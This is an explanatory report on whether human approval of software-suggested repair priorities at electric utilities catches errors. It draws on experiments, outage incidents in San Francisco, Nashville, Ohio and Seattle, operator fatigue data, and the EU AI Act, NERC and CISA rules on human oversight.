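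People helped most when they noticed something the software had missed. In one game, some deliveries never arrived, but the optimiser kept counting them as stock in transit. The language model did not always detect this, and participants responded by ordering more. A repair tool that assumes a crew has reached its last assigned site could make a similar mistake, which an operator who hasn't heard from the crew might notice.

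Doctors gained much less from a language model in a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The 50 doctors had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The model was so far ahead that the doctors would mostly have gained by following it more, whereas the person and the model in the ordering game were about equally good and made different mistakes, so each could correct the other.

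A training-room replay of past storms could include this test by comparing the customer-hours lost when operators have no ranking, when the software's ranking is followed exactly, and when operators can edit that ranking. If the replay left out the original radio messages and phone calls, the operators would have nothing to add, and the software alone would almost certainly appear to do better.

### First use and the hundredth use

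A result from someone's first day with a tool may not last. Wang and Baiocchi separate a tool's effect into an immediate effect and a habituation effect. In an invented example, operators make the right decision 70% of the time without software and 80% the first time they use it. The immediate effect is a gain of 10 percentage points, which is all a one-day trial would measure. After many uses, the operators check less and are right only 74% of the time, so the habituation effect is a loss of 6 points. The lasting benefit, which Wang and Baiocchi call the global effect, is the sum of the two, or 4 points.

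If the software then fails and the operators are right only 66% of the time on their own, the skilling effect is a loss of 4 percentage points compared with people who never had the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a related danger, in which people who have worked with a biased system keep making the same kind of error when they work without it.

The effect can also grow with use. An operator might ignore a new tool at first and gradually learn that it is good at estimating travel times but poor at estimating repairs. The immediate effect would then be close to zero and the habituation effect positive, so a utility that ran only a short trial might give up a useful tool.

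Both ambulance trials randomised individual cases, so the same dispatchers worked with and without the software. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results if using the software changes how people decide without it. Spangler and colleagues looked for such a change and found none. The share of correct decisions made without the marking stayed flat over the trial.

They also found no clear evidence that dispatchers followed the marking more or less often over time. Their best estimate is that the odds of following it fell by about 2% a month, but the data are also compatible with no change. A steady decline at that rate would have taken compliance from roughly 87% at the start to 73% nearly four years later, a drop that would matter to a utility.

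Experience had opposite effects on people's use of algorithms in two of the other experiments. Snyder and colleagues' participants came to accept a good joke-recommending algorithm by default when they were busy. In Normann and colleagues' pricing game, the share choosing the algorithm fell by about five percentage points per game among those who had to give up control and two points among those who did not. The joke recommender kept helping its users, while the pricing algorithm's results depended on what a rival did and were often disappointing. People seem to have responded more to the results they got than to the passage of time.

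An operator who uses a ranking tool in two storms a year might still be almost a new user after several years. But a three-day storm could bring hundreds of suggestions, enough to form a habit before it ends. The habit might then fade before the next storm, and the utility may also have updated the software by then. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the software stays the same throughout a comparison, so a utility should start a new one after any major update.

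### What remains untested in a storm centre

A major storm combines conditions that these experiments mostly studied one at a time. Operators have a long queue, incomplete damage reports and little sleep. Some are experienced dispatchers, and others have come from different jobs to help. They may hear about the software's mistakes immediately but not notice many of its successes. Checking a suggestion may mean reaching a crew that has no phone signal.

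Some of these conditions should make operators accept more suggestions, and others should make them reject more. The overall acceptance rate might therefore hardly change between a quiet day and a storm, even if operators had begun accepting wrong suggestions on routine jobs and rejecting good ones on complicated jobs. Researchers could detect this only with a test that includes both kinds of job and some suggestions they know to be wrong.

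Several more specific predictions follow from the experiments, but none has been tested on repair priorities. Staff on loan from other departments would follow more wrong suggestions than regular dispatchers do. Operators would miss more errors when checking a suggestion takes a phone call than when the answer is on the map. After a crew runs into a flooded road, operators would reject more good suggestions for a while, even for jobs with no flooding nearby. On the third day of a storm in which the tool has worked well, operators would review suggestions faster than on the first day and catch fewer of the tool's mistakes.

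## Incident reports and operators' own accounts

Utility software misled customers during two large power failures in the winter of 2025–26. In San Francisco it gave wrong times for the return of power, and in Nashville it reported that power was back in homes that were still dark. Hearings and reviews later put on public record the errors and some of what people knew at the time. The record doesn't show software choosing the order of repairs in either city, but the errors concerned repair times and the number of customers still waiting, and a repair ranking depends heavily on both.

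### San Francisco: wrong restoration times

Just after 1 p.m. on 20 December 2025, a circuit breaker failed at PG&E's Mission substation in San Francisco and a fire broke out. PG&E shut off the substation to protect firefighters and its staff. More than 130,000 customers lost power, about a third of the city. Most had it back by 10 p.m., Local News Matters reports, but some in the Richmond and Sunset districts waited up to 72 hours.

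PG&E sent customers wrong restoration times during a major outage caused by a substation fire. At a city hearing on 12 February 2026, its chief executive, Sumeet Singh, said that algorithms calculate these times from limited data. SFist's *There's Fresh Friction Between Lurie and PG&E Over Day-of-Blackout Nutcracker Performance* (2026) reports, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, that the company uses an AI model that is usually accurate for small, routine outages.

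PG&E knew the substation was on fire, so anyone who reviewed the estimates that afternoon had good reason to doubt them. A better estimate was harder to produce. Singh told the hearing that the damage was so complex that its extent was difficult to understand. A reviewer can tell that an estimated time is wrong without knowing the right one, so the most useful override may be to withdraw the estimate until someone has inspected the equipment.

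The later estimates were also unreliable. PG&E had promised full restoration on Monday 22 December. At 5 p.m. that day, with about 3,800 customers still without power, PG&E moved the time to 6 a.m. on Tuesday because of "additional complexities in the remaining repair work". Mayor Daniel Lurie said the company's timeline was "not one we can have confidence in any longer", KTVU's *San Francisco power outage* reports. It is unclear whether the model or a person set the Monday time, so human review might not have prevented this error.

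An error of this kind could also put repairs in the wrong order. If software allowed four hours for a repair that would restore 3,800 customers but really take 20 hours, it would calculate a rate of 950 customers per hour of work instead of 190. It would then rank that repair ahead of a two-hour repair to a circuit with 600 customers, which should go first because it would restore 300 per hour.

*PG&E Pressed at San Francisco Hearing Over December Blackout, Vows Operational Reforms*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, says PG&E promised a rapid human override team and more training data. It does not explain what would trigger the team's involvement. One simple trigger would be any outage much larger than those in the model's training data, since a utility could set the threshold in advance and software could detect when an outage exceeded it.

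The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) list PG&E executives, a union representative, city emergency officials and business owners among the speakers, but identify nobody as a dispatcher or control-room operator. The public record therefore contains the company's explanation of the estimates but no account from anyone who was watching them that afternoon.

The hearing also included a dispute over priorities set by people, not software. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, asked why PG&E had restored power to the opera house, where nobody lives, before residential hotels housing elderly people. According to World Journal's *PG&E金山大停電 議員開公聽會究責*, a Chinese-language report, PG&E replied that it had supplied temporary generators at the mayor's request, and that it needed a priority list agreed with the city beforehand. SFist reports that PG&E later withdrew the claim about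 the mayor and said that Lurie had neither requested nor ordered priority for the venue. According to Particle.news, the city's emergency agency said it had only passed on the opera house's request.

A log entry naming who asked for the generator and who approved it would have settled the matter in minutes. An agreed list would also have helped if it had covered generators as well as line repairs. In *Supervisor Alan Wong Holds Accountability Hearing on PG&E Power Outages* (2026), a press release from Wong's office, Mahmood complained that PG&E had no plan for making restoration equitable.

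### Nashville: customers wrongly recorded as restored

An ice storm hit Nashville, Tennessee, on 25 January 2026. At the peak, more than 231,000 Nashville Electric Service (NES) customers, almost half the total, had no power, and full restoration took 16 days (NewsChannel 5's *Independent report finds NES was unprepared for January ice storm*).

Some customers received texts saying that their power was back when it was not. People checked out of hotels and returned to homes that still had no power. The utility's chief executive, Teresa Broyles-Aplin, told a city commission that when a crew repaired one part of a circuit, the system treated customers elsewhere on it as having power too, according to NewsChannel 5's *NES accelerates updates to communications network following winter storm*.

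Suppose a circuit serves 500 customers, and ice has broken both the main line and a side line serving 40 of them. A crew repairs the main line, 460 customers regain power, and the software texts all 500 that their power is back. If the repair list used the same information, it would show no customers waiting on the side line, and a ranking by customers per hour of work would put that line last. The reports describe only wrong messages to customers, so the repair list in Nashville may have been correct.

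An operator who reviewed such a ranking would probably not notice the mistake, because the 40 homes would be missing from it. The customers are the ones who know about the error. Smart meters can normally confirm which homes have power, but according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary of a public meeting, poor communications kept the meters from reporting reliably during the storm. According to the same summary, questioners asked why some nursing homes were missing from the utility's priority lists. A reviewer would have similar trouble noticing those omissions, though an AI-written summary is weak evidence that they occurred.

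The false texts continued after people had pointed them out. The Nashville Electric Service's *NES Feb. 2 Fact Sheet* (2026), issued eight days after the storm, includes a question from residents who were still getting them. The utility apologised and said it was working on its systems. A dispatcher could reopen the ticket for one house after a phone call, but the same assumption would produce another false message after the next repair, until someone changed the software or turned the messages off.

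PA Consulting's *Winter Storm Fern After Action Review for Nashville Electric Service* describes extensive damage to equipment and trees. The biggest avoidable delay seems to have come from a shortage of crews rather than the order of their work. Axios' *After-action report details NES mistakes during ice storm response* (2026), which covers the final review, reports that the utility could have restored power up to five days sooner by calling in outside help earlier. That is nearly a third of the 16-day restoration, but like the savings in a storm replay, it is an estimate of something that did not happen.

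The utility's lack of an adequate tool for predicting damage also slowed its response, according to an earlier report (Axios' *Nashville Electric Service's tech slowed down ice storm response, report finds* (2026)). Managers had to decide how many crews to request without a forecast to accept or reject. A rough forecast checked by a person might have served them better than judgment alone, but the review cannot show whether they would have believed a prediction of the largest outage in the utility's history.

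### Ohio, 2003: an alarm system that stopped working

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected eight US states and Ontario. At 14:14 that day, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped delivering alarms. Three high-voltage lines then went out of service after touching trees. The Los Angeles Times article *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reports the official finding that the operators, unaware of this, "took no action" that might have contained the failure. This happened before the blackout rather than during repairs, so it is not direct evidence about repair priorities, but it is a well-documented example of automation bias.

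FirstEnergy's operators took more than 90 minutes to begin suspecting that their alarms had failed, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. NERC holds the operators partly responsible for not recognising the failure when no new alarms arrived. But an absence of alarms can also mean that nothing is wrong. NERC also notes that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to tell the regional grid coordinator that it had lost its alarms.

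The operators had other sources of information. A spokeswoman for the regional coordinator said its staff and FirstEnergy spoke at least three times as the problems in Ohio grew (Shepard (2003), in *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*). A phone call about trouble on the lines should have led the operators to ask why the control room had received no alarm. A similar case in a storm centre would be a police report of a fallen wire in a district where the OMS shows no outages. The operator should then send someone to the wire and check whether reports from that district are reaching the system.

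### Seattle: a store missing from the map

One reviewer caught an error before it caused harm. The start-up One Concern sold software that predicted earthquake damage so that emergency managers could decide where to send help. T.J. McDonald, who worked for Seattle's office of emergency management, examined a simulated earthquake and saw that a popular big-box store was greyed out on the map. The software had no analysis of the building, so rescuers who relied on it would not have sent immediate help to the shoppers and staff inside. Ohio State University's *This High-Tech Solution to Disaster Response* repeats this account from a 2019 New York Times investigation.

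One Concern's software had ignored a Costco because it relied mainly on residential data, according to Mind Matters (2020). When the company added the store, the University of Washington disappeared from the results, and the damage predictions changed dramatically with each revision. A reviewer who checked only the Costco on the corrected map would have missed the new error. After any update, a utility should rerun the software on a fixed set of past storms and look for repair jobs that have disappeared or moved far in the ranking.

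McDonald had several advantages over a storm-room operator. The earthquake was simulated, so no crew was waiting for an answer. The missing store was large and well known, and the map showed it in grey. A wrong damage estimate for an ordinary office block would have been much harder to spot, because it would have looked like the other estimates.

Dan Ghiorso, a fire chief south of San Francisco, viewed the same product more favourably. He told Route Fifty (*This Small California District Discovered Earthquake Risks It Never Knew It Had*, 2018) that the simulations had confirmed problem areas he had already identified and found new ones. One problem area was on the road his two fire engines used between towns, part of which runs between two bodies of water and could become impassable in an earthquake. The software showed that the quickest alternative was through a nature reserve.

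A chief can reasonably start by testing the software against his local knowledge, and the alternative route was a useful suggestion that he could check by driving it. But he learns least from this test about the places he does not know, where he would depend on the software most. Operators who try a repair-ranking tool on familiar circuits could gain the same incomplete reassurance.

### What incidents leave out

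Investigations follow failures, so the San Francisco case cannot show how often PG&E's model is wrong. The model may have given good estimates for thousands of small outages that never led to a hearing. Similarly, the Seattle case is public largely because journalists went looking for problems with the product. Incident reports also tend to omit the errors that reviewers catch. If a dispatcher notices that a ranking would send a crew to the wrong side of a river and corrects it, there is no incident to report. Incident reports therefore probably make human review look less effective than it is.

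Hindsight also distorts investigators' judgment of the operators. An investigator who knows that the alarms had failed can see that 90 minutes of silence was a clue. But the operators were looking at many things at once, most of which were probably not clues. To judge whether they should have noticed sooner, an investigator would need to know how often the screen was quiet when the alarms were working.

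### Why people distrust or work around their tools

There are few published interviews with storm-room operators about why they reject repair rankings. The closest accounts come from emergency managers and transmission operators, who discuss whether people can check the software as much as whether it is accurate.

San Francisco ended its contract with One Concern in 2019. Mary Ellen Carroll, who led the city's emergency management department at the time, told The New York Times that the city couldn't be at the cutting edge "without knowing for sure that we can validate data". She also called the cost burdensome, so distrust was only part of the reason. Gregory Deierlein, a Stanford earthquake engineer who had consulted for One Concern, told KQED that the company was not fully transparent about its methods, which it treated as proprietary.

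Crews can check a repair-ranking tool's estimates within hours, whereas a city may wait decades for the earthquake that would test a prediction. A utility therefore has less excuse for asking operators to take the tool on trust. It could show them how far the software's past repair-time estimates were from the actual times for each type of job.

Operators may also be unable to tell the software what they know. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis that draws on observation of grid operators, reports that current control-room tools give context and recommendations in one direction only, while operators have to gather information from several fragmented systems. An operator who knows that a road is closed can reject a suggestion but may get it again at the next update. After this happens a few times, ignoring the tool saves time. Eversource's lock and freeze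 commands address part of the problem.

Dominion Energy, a large utility based in Virginia, found that awkward software could slow its dispatchers even when nobody disputed the software's advice. DISTRIBUTECH's *From Truck Cab to Trust*, the summary of a conference session planned for March 2027, describes the company's new system for managing field work. Dispatchers had to move between several screens to manage a single job, and crews had to follow steps that did not match how they worked. This slowed responses to urgent jobs and raised the risk of an assignment going to the wrong crew or to nobody.

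The company then put the dispatchers' work in one place, simplified the crews' steps, and added a sound alert for urgent jobs, including unassigned ones. The alert is especially relevant to human review because it draws attention to jobs missing from every crew's list. The redesign also made it easier for crews to record what they had built, which should improve the network maps that later switching plans and repair suggestions depend on.

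According to the summary, restoration became faster and fewer trucks made wasted trips, but it gives no figures. The speakers come from Dominion and the consultancy Accenture, so this is management's account of the dispatchers' experience, not the dispatchers' own. The system managed jobs and equipment records and did not rank repairs. Extra screens would still matter in a system that did, because an operator who needs one click to approve a suggestion and four screens to check it has an incentive to approve without checking.

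What operators say about a tool can also differ from how they use it. The trust scores for GridOptions came from a questionnaire, which records only what operators say. An operator may call a tool unreliable in an interview but accept nearly all its suggestions on a night shift, or praise it to a manager but work from a paper list. A utility can use interviews to learn why operators override suggestions, but it needs the decision log to find out how common each reason is.

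### Long shifts and the tired reviewer

Human approval catches mistakes only if the reviewer is alert enough to notice them. An EPRI survey on fatigue, published in October 2019, received responses from 1,375 employees at 20 worksites of five US electric utilities. Managers at the sites filled in a separate questionnaire about schedules. The average shift during an emergency restoration was 14.22 hours, and the average restoration lasted 71 hours.

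Someone who works 14 hours and rests for 10 would work about 42 hours in three days. A half-hour drive each way leaves nine hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else. Shifts can be longer. Sumner County Source's *NES Power Outages Update for Jan 29, 2026* (2026) reports that lineworkers were on rotations of 14 to 16 hours during the Nashville storm. That restoration lasted more than five times as long as EPRI's average.

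| EPRI's finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Managers reporting overtime at their site | 94% |
| Managers reporting less than 10 hours between some shifts | 67% |
| Managers reporting rest periods after an emergency restoration | 58% |
| Managers reporting a fatigue risk management plan | 36% |
| Employees saying restoration work affects their decision-making | 72% |
| Employees saying it affects their situational awareness | 71% |
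| Employees saying their employer considers sleep when scheduling shifts | 28% |

EPRI presents the managers' figures as percentages of worksites, but the percentages fit the 36 questionnaires it received better than the 20 sites, so it probably counts some sites more than once. The report also gives two figures for the share of employees who work overtime, 83% in the text and 89% in a table, though overtime is clearly normal either way.

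The survey's main weakness here is that few respondents are likely to have worked in control rooms. EPRI describes them as power delivery workers, power plant workers, front-line supervisors and others. Control-room operators could be less tired than line crews because they work indoors and may have more regular handovers. But EPRI lists long shifts, monotonous tasks, lighting and the time of night as possible causes of fatigue for control-room staff at power plants, and most of these also apply to a storm centre.

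Employees also judged their own performance, and the question did not measure how much worse their decisions became. EPRI cites general research in which sleeping five hours or less reduces cognitive ability by up to 40%, but that figure can't be used to estimate how many more wrong suggestions a tired operator would miss. The survey did not have employees review suggestions at the start and end of a shift.

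Fatigue could substantially raise the break-even error rate from the earlier calculation, in which a 10-minute hold was worthwhile if the software was wrong at least 46% of the time. Suppose the same operator, late in a 14-hour shift, catches only 50% of errors instead of 80%. The software then has to be wrong about 70% of the time for the hold to be worthwhile. If the tired operator also takes 15 minutes instead of 10, the threshold rises to more than 99%, and the hold is almost never worthwhile. These catch rates are invented, but they show that approval can stop saving customer-hours overall long before the operator stops catching errors.

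Review gives better results when crews keep working during it. Results also depend on what the operator has to notice. Entering a new repair time after a troubleshooter calls takes little concentration, but an operator needs situational awareness to realise that the alarms have stopped or that 40 homes are missing from the list. Most of EPRI's respondents said that situational awareness suffers during restoration work.

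Software could help operators notice some of these problems. It could display the time since the last alarm, count calls from customers the OMS lists as restored, and compare the list of critical sites with the city's separate list. None of these checks needs AI, and each would give a tired operator something specific to look into instead of a general duty to stay alert.

A utility cannot, however, drop approvals that protect people, such as the check on a line someone may be touching, just because the operator is tired. EPRI recommends that workers on duty for 12 hours or more take extra precautions or avoid safety-sensitive tasks where possible. The average storm shift in its survey lasts more than 14 hours, so a storm centre that followed this advice would need to hand these approvals to a rested colleague before the shift ended.

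A utility could measure the effect of fatigue by logging the operator's hours on duty with each decision. Comparing operators at different points in their shifts on the same night, with tickets assigned at random from the same queue, would come closer to isolating fatigue than comparing the tenth day of a storm with the first. The comparison between days would be misleading because the jobs left at the end tend to be small and scattered.

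## What laws and grid standards require of the human reviewer

The main AI and grid rules in Europe and North America give people authority over software, but none requires an operator to approve each repair priority or a utility to show that its operators catch wrong suggestions. The strictest rules also do not apply to most storm repair, because they cover safety components in Europe and the high-voltage grid in North America, while most crews repair local lines.

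### The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight of those systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, as of 27 July 2026, the provider (the company that develops the system) must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things. The Act does not mention repair rankings, so the examples in the table are illustrations.

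| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for a repair ranking |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Know that the tool assumes open roads, and notice a district that has stopped producing tickets |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a long run of good suggestions makes the next bad one easier to miss |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 40 is customers minus a penalty for driving, not a count of customers |
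| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Send the crew elsewhere, or recall one already on its way |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Halt the recalculation while every crew keeps its current job |

The provider has to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not require anyone to approve a suggestion before it is carried out. Software that assigned crews by itself could comply if an operator was able to monitor it and step in. The lawmakers made approval mandatory in one case, but wrote no such rule for infrastructure. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

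The utility has duties too. According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. A clerk lent to the storm room and told to approve everything unless a supervisor objects would lack at least the required authority.

Article 14 describes automation bias as relying too much on the system's output. Missing a hazard that the software never listed fits that description less well, although the duty to detect anomalies may cover it. The article contains no warning about algorithm aversion, so a tool whose design led operators to reject good suggestions would not obviously break the rule.

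*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how an inspector could check whether these requirements are met. A checklist can confirm that the screen has a reject button and that the operators attended a course. To test whether operators use the button when they should, someone has to plant wrong suggestions among the right ones and count how many the operators reject. Article 14 sets no minimum for that number. It treats oversight as a backstop for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and record keeping, have been applied.

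### When repair-ranking software counts as high-risk

The Act's Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "safety component" to cover only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. They exclude systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise.

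Software that orders repairs to reduce customer-hours lost closely fits that exclusion. A bad ranking could leave thousands of people without power for an extra day, but a longer outage is not in itself physical harm, so the software would probably fall outside the high-risk class. The hospital with a failing generator is a harder case because patients could die if the repair is late. However, the ranking software does not directly protect the line or the patients, and under the guidelines, it also matters whether a backup could prevent the harm.

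If the same product also blocked any command to energise a line while a crew was working on it, that function would be much more likely to count as a safety component. A program that only sorts jobs by customers per hour of work may not be an AI system under the Act at all, since the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. That exclusion would not cover a neural network that learned to assign crews in simulated storms.

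None of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* concerns repair priorities. The nearest ones are these:

| Example | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Managing trouble tickets in digital networks | No |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage, so that an operator can switch loads | No |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | No |
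| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes |

The distinctions between them are hard to follow. The same list excludes another tool that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, although both tools only inform a human decision. The guidelines are similarly unclear on maintenance. They count detecting the need for an inspection as a safety function if skipping the inspection could lead directly to physical harm, yet their examples of predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines are both outside the class. A tool that sets the order in which an inspector visits cracked poles could arguably fall inside or outside it.

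A utility cannot take a system out of the class just by having a person approve its output. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft makes the system's intended purpose the only test, regardless of human involvement. This is slightly inconsistent with the outage-warning example, where the Commission reasons partly that the software does not act by itself.

The Commission would apply the rule only where an EU country has designated the software's user a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, points out that the same software falls outside the class when a company without the designation uses it. A designated utility need not tell its supplier about its status, because it can ask for compliance in the contract.

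All of this could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, and predicted that even the draft would shape how national authorities read the law.

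### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for systems in Annex III is now 2 December 2027. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among these systems.

McCann FitzGerald explains that the Act will apply to software already in use by then only if its design changes significantly. The exception is software used by a public authority, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that bought a high-risk tool in 2026 and did not change its design might therefore never have to meet Article 14, though a city-owned utility might have to if the law regards it as a public authority.

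Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated on 21 October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. Until a standard covers human oversight, vendors and utilities have to work out for themselves what Article 14 requires of a screen that suggests repair priorities.

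### North American standards for grid operators

NERC's reliability standards became mandatory in the United States after the 2003 blackout. They apply to the bulk power system, which is broadly equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. Federal law excludes local distribution from the standards. They assign duties to companies and operators regardless of the software the operators use.

PER-003, the credentials standard, requires companies to fill their real-time operating positions with certified system operators, who pass an examination and keep their certificates through further training. PER-005, the training standard, requires a company to verify at least once that its operators can perform each reliability task it assigns them. The company draws up the task list, and if it included "check a switching plan that software proposes", it would have to verify that skill too. None of these rules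 comes closer to requiring a test of the reviewer.

A transmission operator's authority comes from the operating standard TOP-001, which requires it to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. A company that receives an instruction must carry it out unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A software suggestion is not binding until an operator adopts it.

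A separate standard, EOP-005, covers restoration. It requires each transmission operator with a part in rebuilding the grid after a blackout to have a plan that starts from power stations able to run without outside supply. The regional reliability coordinator approves the plan in advance, and operators train on restoration every year. Operators energise a path from the first power station to the next, adding just enough customers along the way to keep voltage and frequency stable. Software that put the largest block of customers first could make the whole restart fail, but the operator reviewing its suggestion could check it against the approved plan. A storm-room operator deciding the repair order for 40 broken side lines has no comparably definite plan to check against.

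Official advice on AI in these control rooms is less detailed than the standards. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026) is a March talk for Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in much of Texas. Dziho called AI a tool and not a replacement for operators, and recommended having humans review its suggestions and fitting it into the existing NERC framework. The talk is not binding, and the slides do not explain what the review should consist of.

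One of Dziho's demonstrations shows why that matters. He trained a model to flag points on a test network at risk of voltage trouble. It found 16 of the 21 points that were at risk and wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal ones. A person who reviewed the model's 18 flags could have removed both false alarms but would have had no reason to look at the five points it missed. Likewise, an operator who reviews a repair list line by line can remove wrong entries but has no reason to look for repairs the list omits.

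### Local lines and state rules

A dispatcher does not need a NERC certificate to send crews to broken poles and neighbourhood circuits. In the United States, state utility commissions oversee this work, or city boards and cooperative members do where the city or the members own the utility.

State rules tend to cover the restoration plan and leave decisions about the reviewer to the utility. California's General Order 166, for example, requires electric utilities to have an emergency plan with guidelines for restoration priorities. In general, they should restore critical and essential customers first, and the largest number of customers in the shortest time. Those two aims conflicted in the earlier three-job example, where putting the hospital first added 980 customer-hours. The order has no rule for balancing them, so someone at the utility has to decide, either when setting the software's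 weights or in the storm room. Kentucky's 1995 warning against following priorities rigidly allows an operator to depart from the list but likewise does not require anyone to check it.

A few states have begun to legislate directly on AI in infrastructure. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a company that lets a critical AI system control a critical facility, wholly or partly, to adopt a reasonable risk management policy. The company can decide whether that policy includes human approval. Software that only suggests repair priorities to a dispatcher may not count as controlling the facility, so the requirement might not apply to it.

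### Advice from CISA and its partners

The fullest official guidance is voluntary. On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. The guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but utilities may also apply it to older automation such as FLISR.

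The agencies hold people responsible for physical safety. They advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and they say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. For software that only makes recommendations, such as a crew-ranking tool, they suggest putting those recommendations through the company's existing change procedures. They are most cautious about AI that acts directly, such as automatic switching, because problems can spread before an operator notices them.

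Several of CISA's recommendations would help a reviewer during a storm. The agency wants operators to keep their manual skills, have independent ways to check the software's output, and know when to work without it. It also recommends that vendors disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and that utilities be able to switch AI features off.

Under the guidance, utilities should also learn how often the software raises false alarms and misses real problems, and compare the false alarm rate with how common the problem is. Suppose 1,000 storm reports include 20 live wires on the ground, and a program catches 18 of them but also flags 10% of the other 980 reports. It produces 116 alerts, of which 98 are false, which an operator would not expect from a tool described as "90% accurate".

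These are error rates for the software, and the guidance has no equivalent for the human reviewer. Its hypothetical business case for predicting generator failures sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but no target for how many bad predictions the maintenance staff should catch.

| Rule | Person present | Authority over the software | Shown to catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
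| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | Yes, an overseer, but no approval of each output | Yes, to override and stop | No |
| NERC standards (transmission) | Yes, certified operators | Yes, through authority over the grid | Only if the company lists it as a task |
| California's General Order 166 (local distribution) | Left to the utility | Left to the utility | No |
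| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Left to the company's policy | Left to the company's policy | No |
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | Advised, especially for critical actions | Advised | No |

### Who answers for an approved priority

The duties in these rules fall mainly on companies. The AI Act binds the provider and the organisation using the system, NERC's penalties apply to the companies registered with it, and a state commission regulates the utility. An operator who clicks "approve" does not take on the company's legal responsibility for where the crew was sent. But the log records the operator's name, and after a bad storm an employer could be tempted to blame that person for what went wrong.

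Whether that is fair depends on what the operator could have known and changed. If a troubleshooter had reported that a job needed three hours and the operator approved a ranking based on six hours, the mistake is at least partly the operator's. If the ranking was calculated correctly but gave a nursing home too little weight, the managers who chose the weight should answer for it. An operator who has 30 seconds per suggestion and no authority to reject any can hardly review them.

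CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from that of any human user, so that investigators can tell which decisions came from the software. A utility would also need to log each person's decisions under a separate identity, to avoid disputes like the one over San Francisco's opera house.

### The argument over mandatory approval

In official guidance, CISA and its partners argue for keeping a person in the decision because operators supply context the software lacks, can detect its errors, and stay in practice for an emergency through regular involvement. Dziho's advice to the Texas grid companies also supports this. Context is often decisive in sending out repair crews, since the operator may be the only one who knows that a bridge is out. Requiring a person's approval also gives the public somebody to question, which matters when one district waits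 days longer for repairs than the next.

Utilities that have automated their switching, such as NSTAR, are examples that support the opposing view about delay. But their decisions were about rerouting power, where a few minutes matter more than in repair.

The other objection is that the review may be nominal. One person interviewed for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it. CISA lists a similar risk, that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses and lose the skills to manage without it. The experiments on wrong advice support both concerns.

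The strongest argument for approval is that an operator needs the authority to redirect a crew and a quick way to learn about the bridge. Neither requires crews to wait for approval, except before energising a line.

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, has proposed moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the plan to democratic review. A utility could do something similar by reporting to its state commission, before each storm season, the share of planted errors its operators caught in a training replay. Small utilities would find this expensive, and a commission would have to avoid reading too much into one exercise with a dozen operators. Even so, the report would give the commission some evidence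 of whether human review works, which the existing rules do not require.
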